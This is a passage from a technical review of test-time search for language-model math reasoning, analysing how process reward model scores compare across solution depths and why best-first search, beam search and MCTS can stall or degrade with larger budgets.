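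With the Math-Shepherd PRM, both corrections made calibration worse on AIME, raising ECE by an average of 48% for optimal transport and 56% for quantile regression. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, optimal transport raised ECE from 0.220 to 0.550. The researchers say their method can't recover from a PRM whose ranking is unreliable, and that it is sensitive to differences between training and test problems.

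### Ranking problems and ranking nodes

A search compares only nodes from the same problem, but ECE and Brier scores usually pool nodes from many problems. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every answer 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores couldn't distinguish between two answers to the same question. Lowering all scores on AIME problems would reduce ECE without changing any decision in best-first search.

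This could explain much of the improvement on AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's individual solutions to AIME problems are correct 8.9% of the time. If its nodes have about the same average success rate, predicting that average for every node would give a Brier score of at most 0.089 × 0.911, or 0.081. The corrected PRM's Brier score is 0.072. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the limit is 0.121 and the corrected score is 0.069, so the PRM must be doing more than predicting the average, although it may only be separating easier AIME problems from harder ones.

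AUROC has the same weakness. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it as follows:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem always gets 0.5 within problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) has an example with two questions and ten answers to each, in which the pooled AUROC is 0.9 and the AUROC for each question is 0.5. One way to get these numbers is for the model to answer nine of ten correctly on one question and one of ten on the other, with a high score for all answers to the first question and a low score for all answers to the second. Only 18 of the 100 right–wrong pairs then come from the same question.

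The difference between pooled and within-problem AUROC is large in practice. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts from a model's hidden states, after only four tokens, whether its solution will be correct. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but the within-problem AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), methods that monitored an agent during its run had pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75 and within-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54.

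Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect on choices between answers. GPT-5, a far larger model than the PRMs here, scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking it directly which was better raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

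None of these three studies tested PRM step scores in a search tree. PRMs clearly provide some information for choosing between solutions to the same problem, since using them to choose among 64 solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B from 46.6% to 64.4%. But those solutions were finished, so the improvement is little evidence of how well PRM scores compare a shallow node with a deep one.

### Checking calibration by depth

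Park and colleagues pool all depths in their calibration results, and so do Ma and colleagues. The closest published measurement by depth seems to be in *VinePPO* (2024), which examines the value network that PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains alongside a policy. It compares the network's estimates with averages over 256 rollouts per step, which have a standard error of at most about 0.03. The network's error grew as solutions progressed. *VinePPO* suggests this is because early steps resemble the training data, while later ones are more varied. The network was used to guide training, not a search, and larger errors at deep nodes don't show whether a search would favour those nodes or neglect them.

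Other findings by depth disagree:

- *ReARTeR* (2025), on reasoning with retrieved documents, reports that PRMs are less accurate at shallow nodes than at deep ones. If accuracy here means predicting how a solution will end, the same would be true of exact success probabilities, because more remains undecided at shallow nodes.
- In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), ECE rises with each step. The score is the model's own token probability, and only longer solutions reach the later steps, so the later figures may come from harder problems.
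- *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked search agents to state their confidence. Halfway through a task it averaged 77%, although only 31% of the tasks succeeded, and the ECE was 0.46. At the end it averaged 65% and the ECE was 0.34.

A direct check would be to estimate the success probability of nodes at several depths with rollouts, then group the nodes by score and depth. If nodes that score about 0.7 succeed 50% of the time at depth 2 and 70% of the time at depth 8, the scores mean different things at those depths. The rollouts need the same remaining budget as the search. Bulut found apparent breakthroughs partway through a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions when continuations were limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens. These were points where the remaining work began to fit the budget. With 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from just the first 16 tokens of its solutions.

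Grouping by depth doesn't remove differences between problems, because deep nodes come disproportionately from problems with long solutions. A stricter test would use pairs of nodes from the same problem at different depths and count how often the node with the higher success probability also has the higher score. The two nodes should lie on different branches, since the search never chooses between a node and its own descendants.

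The test should report accuracy separately for pairs where the shallow node is better and pairs where the deep node is better. Suppose that success probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1 at both depths, that deep scores equal these probabilities, and that shallow scores equal their square roots. The scores then order 83% of all pairs correctly, but every error occurs when the deep node is better, and a third of those pairs are ordered incorrectly.

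Park and colleagues have already published much of the data for this test: questions, partial solutions and estimated success probabilities, with eight solutions per question. Eight rollouts per node are enough to rank nodes only when their probabilities are far apart. Because nodes from one problem are not independent, an analyst would estimate uncertainty by resampling whole problems instead of single nodes, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does for programs.

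### Nodes that a search has selected

Park and colleagues prove that adaptive best-of-N succeeds with probability at least about 0.89 if it uses the 10th percentile and C = 0.99 and can always recognise a correct solution. They assume an unlimited budget and test cases from the same population as the calibration data. The second assumption fails for AIME problems if the calibration data come from MATH. It also fails for beam search and best-first search, even when the problems resemble those in the calibration data, because after the first round these methods work from nodes selected by earlier scores.

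Suppose that half of all problems are easy, with a success probability of 0.9 at every node, and half are hard, with a success probability of 0.1 at every node. The PRM gives a high score to every node of an easy problem and, by mistake, to one in ten nodes of a hard problem. Among nodes that the policy samples normally, those with a high score succeed 83% of the time, so a well-calibrated PRM would set the high score at 0.83. Now suppose that a search generates 16 candidates for each problem and keeps the one with the highest score. On a hard problem, at least one of the 16 gets a high score 81% of the time. Of the nodes that the search keeps with a score of 0.83, only 54% succeed.

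Choosing the highest-scoring of the 16 candidates spoils calibration here because they share a problem, and the low scores of the other 15 are evidence that the problem is hard. A model that scores each node separately can't use that evidence. If the candidates came from 16 unrelated problems, the winner's score would still be right on average. The calibration data should therefore come from the frontiers of the search that will use the scores, with the same number of candidates per node.

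## What happened when searches compared scores across depths?

Two studies each compared best-first search with beam search and MCTS, using the same policy and scores for all three. Best-first search failed badly in one study and did about as well as the other methods in the other. Cinquin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy, with a Qwen PRM of the same size, on 23 sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on GSM8K, with a value model of the same size that they trained for the policy.

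| | Qwen, 23 sets: accuracy | Qwen, 23 sets: tokens | Qwen, GSM8K: accuracy | Llama, GSM8K: accuracy | Llama, GSM8K: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 72.7% | 1 | 96.4% | 81.9% | 1 |
| Beam search | 71.8% | 2.5 | 96.7% | 82.8% | 1.9 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 | 96.7% | 83.8% | 12.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 | 46.3% | 82.4% | 3.0 |

The token columns show how much text each method generated as a multiple of best-of-N, where N was 8 for Qwen and 10 for Llama. Every search generated more text than best-of-N. With the Llama models, best-first search beat best-of-10 by half a percentage point, or about seven problems, but ten more samples per problem might have closed that gap with fewer tokens than the search used. With the Qwen models, no search had a higher average than best-of-8.

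### Nearly half the searches never reached an answer

Cinquin and colleagues ran a best-first search that sampled eight next steps from each node it expanded and stopped at the first terminal node. It reached one in only 52.7% of cases, compared with 98.2% for best-of-8. Some limit must have ended the other searches, but the paper doesn't state it.

Most of the lost accuracy came from problems the search didn't finish. If those counted as wrong, the search was right on roughly 87% of the problems it did finish. The finished problems were probably easier, so this figure doesn't show that the search chose its answers well.

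The token counts suggest that the search often switched branches instead of finishing one. A best-first search that stayed on one branch would write eight candidates for each step of one solution, about as much text as eight complete solutions. The actual search wrote eight times that amount. Best-of-8 solutions averaged 9.7 steps, so if steps are about equally long, the search extended nearly 80 nodes per problem and still often failed to complete a ten-step solution.

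Beam search used the same PRM's step scores and finished 98.7% of the time, because every round takes all its nodes one step deeper. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses beam search and describes best-first search as an extension of the same scheme. In practice, the two searches were 26 percentage points apart with identical models, though the description may be reasonable for the theory.

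This version of MCTS also avoided the problem. The policy finishes a solution from each new node and the PRM scores only the finished solution, so the search never uses a partial solution's score. One odd result lowers MCTS's average accuracy. It got 31.7% on the science questions of MMLU, where best-of-8 got 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. The averages weight every set equally, and the scores on two of the sets imply that they contain only 14 problems each.

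### A depth correction that may be misprinted

Cinquin and colleagues also tried a depth-aware version, which was supposed to favour deeper nodes. The paper gives its priority as

$$h(s) = f(s)\,\bigl(M - d(s)\bigr)$$

where f is the PRM score, d is the node's depth, and M is the maximum depth. But M − d gets smaller as nodes get deeper. With M = 20, a node at depth 1 with a score of 0.60 has a priority of 11.4, and a node at depth 10 with a score of 0.95 has a priority of only 9.5. The printed formula would make the search more reluctant to go deep.

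The results moved in the opposite direction. The share of searches that reached a terminal node rose from 52.7% to 57.1%, and average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 48.1%, with gains on 16 of the 23 sets. The program may have used a different formula from the one in the paper, but the paper doesn't link to search code that would settle this. Until someone checks, the 48.1% is not evidence about whether correcting for depth works.

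### Searching among siblings with an index

The search proposed in the paper compares scores only among siblings. It uses Weitzman's index (called a Gittins index in the paper) to decide when to stop sampling next steps. If the index exceeds the best score so far, the search samples another next step. Otherwise, it moves to the best candidate and never backtracks.

The index search got 70.5% right with a fixed penalty of 0.05 per sample and 71.4% with a penalty that rises as the budget runs out. A simpler search that always takes the best of six samples got 71.6%. The index search used 1.6 times as many tokens as the simpler search with the fixed penalty and 2.6 times as many with the rising one.

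The scale of the scores may be part of the reason. No score can exceed 1, so with a cost of 0.05 the search must stop sampling once any candidate scores 0.95. If the PRM routinely scores ordinary steps that high, the index rarely makes a difference.

### Does reliability fall with depth?

Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM, which they say becomes less reliable "with reasoning depth". They measured the correlation between a node's score and whether the solution containing it ends in a correct answer. The correlation is about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. By this measure, the PRM becomes more reliable with depth, because deeper steps are closer to the answer.

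Some of this decline would occur even with perfect scores. Let S be the score of a node and Y the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the scores are calibrated, nodes with score S succeed with probability S, so the average of SY equals the average of S². The average of Y equals the average of S. The covariance is then

$$\text{Cov}(S,Y) = \mathbb{E}[S^2] - \mathbb{E}[S]^2 = \text{Var}(S)$$

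Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\text{Corr}(S,Y) = \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_Y}$$

For calibrated scores, the correlation between scores and outcomes is the spread of the scores divided by the spread of the outcomes. For a given set of solutions, the outcomes have the same spread at every step. The spread of exact success probabilities grows, because the probabilities have no drift and each step adds variation.

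In the algebra problem, every solution has the same score at the root, so the scores there can't distinguish solutions that will succeed from those that will fail. After the first step, the scores are 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The standard deviation of the outcomes is 0.50, so the correlation is 0.54. At the last step, the scores are 0 or 1 and the correlation is 1. A lower correlation near the start of a solution is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. The same applies to the lower accuracy at shallow nodes that *ReARTeR* calls "early-step bias".

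The correlation of 0.5 near the end is more informative than the decline. An exact success probability would have a correlation close to 1 there, because little of the solution is left to generate. The PRM may therefore fall further short of what is possible at the end of a solution than at the beginning.

The measurement also can't detect when scores at one depth are too high or too low relative to those at other depths, which is the kind of error that matters most to best-first search. Adding 0.2 to every score at one depth leaves the correlation at that depth unchanged. Replacing the scores of the four first steps in the algebra problem with their square roots also leaves the correlation at 0.54, even though this distortion can make best-first search extend the wrong node.

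The nodes ten steps from the end are also an unrepresentative sample, because they all come from solutions longer than the average of 9.7 steps. Selecting nodes by the final length of their solutions uses information that no scoring model had at the time, and the derivation doesn't strictly hold for nodes selected this way.

*PRMBench* (2025), which tests whether models can find wrong steps, provides better evidence that early scores are weak. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval, found errors more accurately the later they occurred, while proprietary language models did about equally well at every position. Uncertainty about the rest of the solution doesn't explain the PRMs' lower accuracy on early errors, because each step is already right or wrong.

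At least one of the eight finished solutions sampled was correct on 79.8% of problems, but the PRM picked a correct one on only 72.7%. Cinquin and colleagues also take this gap as evidence that the PRM estimates the value of nodes poorly. The gap shows that the PRM misranks finished solutions, but it is weak evidence about how the PRM scores partial ones. The three largest gaps are also on multiple-choice sets, where one of eight attempts can easily be right by luck.

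Similar accuracy in choosing among solutions also doesn't mean that PRMs judge individual steps equally well. *PRMBench* lists seven PRMs whose average accuracy in choosing among eight solutions lies between 72.7% and 75.1%, while their scores for judging steps range from 47.0 to 65.5.

### How noise makes a search change branches

Wang and colleagues trace the inefficiency of tree search to noisy scores and duplicate nodes. In their pilot study on GSM8K, the value model's scores for ten correct solutions to the same problem often differed widely, especially on hard problems. An exact success probability would be 1 for every finished correct solution. They attribute the differences partly to style and phrasing.

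This kind of noise makes best-first search leave a branch for others that are no better. Suppose a node has ten children, and they and their own children are all equally good, but each score contains an independent random error. The search expands the child with the highest score and gets ten new nodes. It stays on this branch only if the highest score among the new nodes is above the highest score among the other nine children.

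It goes back if the two highest of the 20 scores both belong to the original ten:

$$\frac{10}{20}\times\frac{9}{19} \approx 0.24$$

In this example, about a quarter of searches switch branches immediately, although no branch is better than another. The switching doesn't depend on depth, because the errors average zero at every depth. As the search continues, the frontier accumulates more leftover nodes that the search can return to. Wang and colleagues warn that frequent switching can leave many promising solutions unfinished when the search ends.

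Noise also hurts beam search, since a random error can permanently remove a good node, but it can't stop the search from getting deeper.

### Steadier scores

The labels used to train the value model were noisy. For each GSM8K training question, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 complete solutions, all starting from the problem statement, so a node partway through a solution would normally be labeled with a single outcome, 1 or 0, even if its true success probability was 0.6.

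They replaced these labels with a target from reinforcement learning called TD(λ), short for temporal difference. It mixes the outcome with the model's own scores for later nodes in the same solution:

$$G_i^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{t=1}^{T-i-1}\lambda^{t-1}\,v(s_{i+t}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-i-1}\,G_i$$

Here i is the node's depth, T is the number of steps in the solution, v is the model's current score, and G_i is the outcome. The value of λ is 0.8, and the target is capped at 1.

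In a five-step solution, the target for the first node of branch B is a weighted sum of the next three nodes' scores, with weights of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13, and the outcome, with a weight of 0.51. If those nodes score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 and the solution succeeds, the target is 0.86. If another continuation scores 0.55, 0.40 and 0.10 and then fails, the target is 0.19. The two targets for the same node differ by 0.67, whereas labels based only on the outcome would be 1 and 0. The outcome has less weight in longer solutions, falling to 0.17 in the first node's target when the solution has ten steps.

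This works because exact success probabilities have no drift, so the scores of later nodes are valid evidence about the current one. TD(λ) therefore also pulls scores at different depths onto a common scale, which ordinary labels do only indirectly. However, any error in the later scores passes to the earlier ones.

The other remedy is to train two value models and average their scores. If their errors were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the standard error by about 30%.

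Together, the two changes raised the accuracy of best-first search on GSM8K from 82.4% to 84.7% and reduced its token use by 9%. Wang and colleagues also tested the changes in a search that merged duplicate nodes. TD(λ) alone raised that search's accuracy from 83.6% to 84.3%, averaging alone raised it to 84.8%, and both together raised it to 85.2%.

Better comparisons across depths can explain at most a small part of these gains. The same changes raised beam search from 82.8% to 84.6% and MCTS from 83.8% to 85.4%. Beam search gained 1.8 percentage points even though it doesn't normally compare depths, so most of best-first search's 2.3-point gain probably came from less noise in general. The 0.5-point difference between the two gains is about seven problems.

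For MATH500, Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data. They left out TD(λ) because the Math-Shepherd labels already come from several rollouts per step. Averaging two PRMs raised the accuracy of best-first search from 38.2% to 38.8%, a gain of three problems, and used 17% more tokens.

### Merging duplicate nodes

A policy prompted for ten next steps often generates the same one several times. Wang and colleagues give the example of "3+4=7" and "4+3=7". A search treats such duplicates as separate nodes with separate scores, and may extend all of them.

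*State merging* groups such nodes. After each expansion, a small model turns every new node into a vector, and a clustering algorithm combines nodes whose vectors are close. The merged node takes the highest score in its group.

An off-the-shelf embedding model tended to overlook differences in numbers, so Wang and colleagues trained it on labelled pairs of nodes. They labelled two nodes as duplicates if swapping one for the other barely changed the probability that the policy gave to a continuation. The training raised the model's correlation with human judgments of whether two steps are equivalent from 0.46 to 0.88 on GSM8K, but the correlation reached only 0.66 on MATH.

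Merging cut the tokens best-first search used on GSM8K from about 2,470 to 880 per problem, and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.6%. On MATH500, tokens fell from 6,510 to 2,890 and accuracy slipped from 38.2% to 38.0%, a difference of one problem. MCTS saved even more on GSM8K, dropping from 10,700 tokens to 3,030, but beam search saved only a quarter because it extends a fixed number of nodes with or without merging.

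The saving in best-first search is consistent with the path-switching explanation. If all ten siblings in the earlier example are duplicates, merging them leaves one node, and the search has no sibling to jump back to. The 880 tokens are close to the minimum for this kind of search. Generating ten candidates per step on a single branch, without switching, would use roughly as many tokens as ten complete solutions, which take about 830.

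Wang and colleagues call the combination of merging and steadier scores FETCH. With it, best-first search got 85.2% right with 870 tokens, while best-of-10 got 81.9% with 830. This is a fairer comparison than the one with plain best-first search, and the search did clearly better.

The benefit was largest for long solutions. FETCH raised accuracy from 63.9% to 69.6% on problems that need at least six steps, and from 89.8% to 91.4% on those that need fewer than four. Longer problems give a search more depths to compare, but they are also harder and leave more room for improvement.

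### Why did best-first search collapse in only one study?

Neither study tried the other's scoring model, so any explanation is an inference from two set-ups that differ in many ways.

Problem length doesn't explain much. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and best-first search worked on them with the Llama models. With the Qwen models, it fell furthest behind best-of-8 on GSM8K, by 50 percentage points. The Qwen policy may split its solutions into more steps than a Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

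Wang and colleagues trained their GSM8K value model on solutions from the policy that the search used, which should help. Such training can't be essential, though, because best-first search also did well on MATH500, where the PRM's training data came from elsewhere. It solved 38.2% of the problems, compared with 37.8% for beam search and 35.2% for best-of-10. When they paired their 8-billion-parameter value models with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy, beam search still got 91.1% on GSM8K, ahead of 89.3% for majority voting. They didn't test best-first search with that policy.

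The training target is a more likely cause. The Llama value model was trained to predict success, while the target for Zhang and colleagues' Qwen PRM is closer to step correctness. Under that target, a nearly finished solution need not score higher than a correct first step.

A model's training target can affect how well it ranks partial solutions, even within one depth. In the beam-search experiments of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, a model trained only on final outcomes ranked partial solutions well, while a PRM trained on automatically generated step labels did substantially worse.

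On easy problems, best-first search could stall even with perfect scores. The Qwen models solve about 96% of GSM8K, so most partial solutions probably have a success probability close to 1, whatever their depth. If all of them scored exactly 1, a search that broke ties in favour of older nodes would extend every node at depth 1, then every node at depth 2. With eight children per node, it would extend 73 nodes before extending any at depth 3, and the actual search extended only about 80 on average. Real scores seldom tie exactly, but a PRM that gave 0.99 to first steps and 0.98 to later ones would have the same effect. The Llama policy solved only 65.7% of GSM8K in a single attempt, so its partial solutions differed more in quality and the value model had more differences to detect.

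Other tests suggest that Qwen PRMs do give high scores too freely. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that a 7-billion-parameter version accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM tended to flag errors later than they occurred. A node with an early mistake would then keep its high score on the frontier while its descendants' scores fell, which would draw the search back to shallow nodes. The Math-Shepherd PRM, by contrast, often rejected correct early steps. That would favour deep nodes and help a search finish, which may partly explain why best-first search worked on MATH500 with a PRM trained on the same data.

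Budgets and stopping rules probably also played a part. Compared with a search that goes straight down one branch, the search by Wang and colleagues generated about three times as much text on GSM8K and five times as much on MATH500. The search by Cinquin and colleagues generated eight times as much, even though a limit cut many of their searches short. So best-first search moved between branches in both studies, but with the Llama and Mistral models it usually seems to have reached an answer in time. Neither paper reports the maximum number of nodes a search could extend, and a higher limit could explain some of the difference.

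## Why can a larger search budget make results worse?

Raising the limit on how many nodes a best-first search may extend only lets the search run longer. But a larger budget can also allow more children per node, a wider beam or more simulations in MCTS. The search then picks the highest score from a larger set, and when scores contain random errors, the highest one is often high because of its error.

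### Ten shallow alternatives

Suppose the frontier holds a deep node with a success probability of 0.80 and an exact score. It also holds ten shallow nodes with a success probability of 0.60. Their scores have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.15. A shallow node outscores the deep one if its error exceeds 0.20, which happens 9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

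$$1-(1-0.091)^{10} \approx 0.62$$

The highest of the ten shallow scores averages 0.83. Best-first search extends a worse node 62% of the time, even though the scoring model is right on average about every node. This falls to 57% if the deep node's score has the same kind of error as the shallow scores.

A bias that depends on depth adds to this effect. The table shows what happens when every shallow score is also too high or too low by a fixed amount.

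| Bias in shallow scores | One given node outscores the deep node | At least one of 10 does | At least one of 30 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 2% | 21% | 50% |
| None | 9% | 62% | 94% |
| +0.05 | 16% | 82% | 99% |
| +0.10 | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The detour may not end after one extension. Suppose the shallow nodes' children also have a success probability of 0.60 and scores with the same errors. If m shallow nodes are waiting, each extension adds K children, and each node outscores the deep one with probability p, the average number of extensions before the search returns to the deep node is

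$$mp\,\bigl(1 + Kp + (Kp)^2 + \dots\bigr) = \frac{mp}{1-Kp}$$

as long as Kp is below 1. With ten nodes waiting and no bias, this is 1.4 extensions for four children per node and 10.4 for ten children. With eleven children, Kp exceeds 1, and the search may never return. A bias of +0.05 that also affects the children lowers this threshold from eleven children to seven, and a bias of +0.10 lowers it to four. For comparison, Cinquin and colleagues sampled eight children per node and Wang and colleagues sampled ten. Real errors are probably not independent, since a child's text contains its parent's. The children of an overrated node are then likely to be overrated too, which would lengthen the detour.

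Although these scores are unbiased, they are not calibrated, because shallow nodes that score above 0.80 succeed only 60% of the time. A calibrated model that could not distinguish the ten nodes would score each one 0.60, and the search would stay with the deep node.

### How wide should a beam be?

Beam search normally compares nodes at one depth, but it too picks the highest of many noisy scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a single round of selection. One of n candidates is correct, and its true quality exceeds that of the other n − 1 by Δ. Every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. By extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, the highest of the wrong candidates' scores is on average about

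$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

above their true quality. The correct candidate gets only one draw, so its score has no such advantage. Setting the advantage equal to Δ gives the largest pool for which the model predicts that search will help:

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the experiments, a beam of width k produces k² candidates per round, so the largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. This width is 1 when Δ equals σ, 2 when Δ is twice σ, and 9 when Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scoring model should therefore allow a much wider beam.

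The tests used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, and three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of runs scored nodes by perplexity, which is higher when the policy assigns lower probability to its own text. The other set used the 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd PRM.

| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
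| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The two scoring methods clearly differ, but the losses under perplexity are less certain. Llama's drop of 5.4 points is about one and a half times its standard error, if the two runs are treated as independent. With the PRM, accuracy was highest at width 4, the widest beam tested, so the experiments don't show where a wider beam starts to lower accuracy. At that width, running one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single A100 GPU.

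The results fit the formula but don't test it closely, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ. The formula also doesn't show when search becomes worse than no search. In the ten-alternatives example, Δ is 0.20 and σ is 0.15, so the formula limits the useful pool to three candidates. Yet with all eleven candidates and equally noisy scores, the search still picks the best node 43% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

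The model makes large pools look bad because it assumes that they contain only one correct candidate, whatever their size. If ten of 110 candidates were correct, the share would still be one in eleven, but the highest-scoring candidate would be correct about 69% of the time. Independent errors of equal size can't push accuracy below that of a single sample, because even a score that was pure noise would only make the choice random. If the losses under perplexity are real, they must have another cause, such as a consistent preference for some kind of wrong solution.

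Dalal and colleagues examined 25 cases in which a single sample was right and the width-4 beam was wrong. The beam's solution consistently had the better perplexity, which they take as evidence for their explanation. But a search that keeps the best-scoring of up to 16 candidates at every step will usually end with a better score than a single sample, whether its answer is right or wrong. They also found that in 44% of 2,770 selections guided by perplexity, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1, so small errors could easily have changed the order. This measurement is more useful in practice because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

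### Where repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independent sampling in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 7-billion-parameter Mistral and DeepSeekMath policies. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of the finished solutions is correct. The beam search kept between 1 and 32 partial solutions. At every step, it generated eight candidates for each one and used either a value model or a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data to select which to keep.

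On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. Search was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, sampling overtook value-guided search at only four solutions. The table shows the lead of search over sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, for the DeepSeekMath policy. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

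| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Value-guided search fell furthest behind on the harder problems. The deficit also grew when the training data included no problems at the test problems' difficulty level. At 32 solutions, the deficit on Level 5 problems was 32.8 points when training excluded Level 5 problems and 23.9 points when it included them.

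The comparison matches the number of finished solutions but not the number of tokens. The search writes eight candidates for every step it keeps, so sampling would be further ahead for the same number of tokens. However, coverage favours independent samples, because solutions in a beam often share early steps and so tend to fail together. The search's lower coverage matters directly when a checker can pick out a correct solution. When the search has to choose an answer itself, a smaller set with a higher proportion of correct solutions could still be better.

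Search can fall behind sampling without itself getting worse, so a second experiment by Yu and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a larger budget can do harm. They kept the beam size at eight and increased the number of candidates, and coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. They then looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the pool grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, meaning one from which the policy could still reach the right answer. But the share of problems for which the scoring model kept a valid candidate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

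They also found that 77% to 89% of failures under the value model happened because the search discarded every valid candidate at some step. In the rest, the policy had generated no valid candidate. The 77% to 89% range probably overstates how often the value model was at fault, because a candidate counted as valid if any of 4 rollouts on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, reached the correct answer. A candidate with a success probability of 0.05 passes the 16-rollout test 56% of the time, and a good value model should often rank such a candidate low.

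Yu and colleagues found that choosing candidates almost at random worked better than keeping those with the highest scores. They sampled eight of 64 candidates using a softmax over the scores at a temperature of 10. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this makes the best-scored candidate at most about 10% likelier to be drawn than the worst. Compared with keeping the top eight, sampling raised the share of selections that kept a valid candidate by 6.1 percentage points on MATH, and by 11.2 points on Level 5 problems when training had left that level out. The top eight may be near-copies of one another, in which case one scoring error can eliminate all the alternatives. The test measured individual selections, so it doesn't show how many more problems a complete search would solve.

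### More simulations, lower accuracy

In MCTS, a larger budget usually means more simulations, which are descents from the root. Ugadiarov and colleagues compared the PUCT-based search of the game program AlphaZero with their own version, ReSCALE. They tested both on GSM8K and Game24, which asks for an expression that makes 24 from four numbers, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and a value model built on it.

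| Budget | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: AlphaZero | GSM8K: ReSCALE | Game24: AlphaZero | Game24: ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Each accuracy figure is an average over several settings. The drop on GSM8K is 3.1 points, and the standard deviation across settings is less than 1 point at each of the two larger budgets. On Game24 the drop is 1.4 points and the standard deviation is about 1, so that evidence is weaker. The larger budgets also allowed wider and deeper trees, so the number of simulations may not be the only cause. Best-of-32 got 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens, while the AlphaZero search used five times as many tokens for roughly the same accuracy.

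Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that AlphaZero's search had spent most of its visits on a few steps. Larger budgets made this concentration worse, and the program favours the most visited step when choosing. But uneven visits alone don't prove that something went wrong, since MCTS is supposed to concentrate on promising steps. A comparison with the trees behind correct answers would make the diagnosis stronger.

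ReSCALE keeps the policy and the value model as they are and changes how the search chooses steps. At the root, it begins with *Gumbel sampling*. Each candidate step a gets the score

$$g(a) + \ln p(a), \qquad g(a) = -\ln(-\ln u)$$

where p is the policy's probability for the step and u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each step. With noise of this particular shape, a step with a probability of 0.4 comes first exactly 40% of the time. Taking the M highest scores therefore gives M different steps, drawn according to the policy's probabilities but without repeats.

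*Sequential halving* then divides the simulations among those M steps. With eight steps and 24 simulations, there are three rounds of eight simulations:

- In round one, each of the eight steps gets one simulation, and the search drops the worse half.
- In round two, each of the remaining four gets two simulations, and the search again drops half.
- In round three, the last two get four simulations each, and the better one becomes the next step of the solution.

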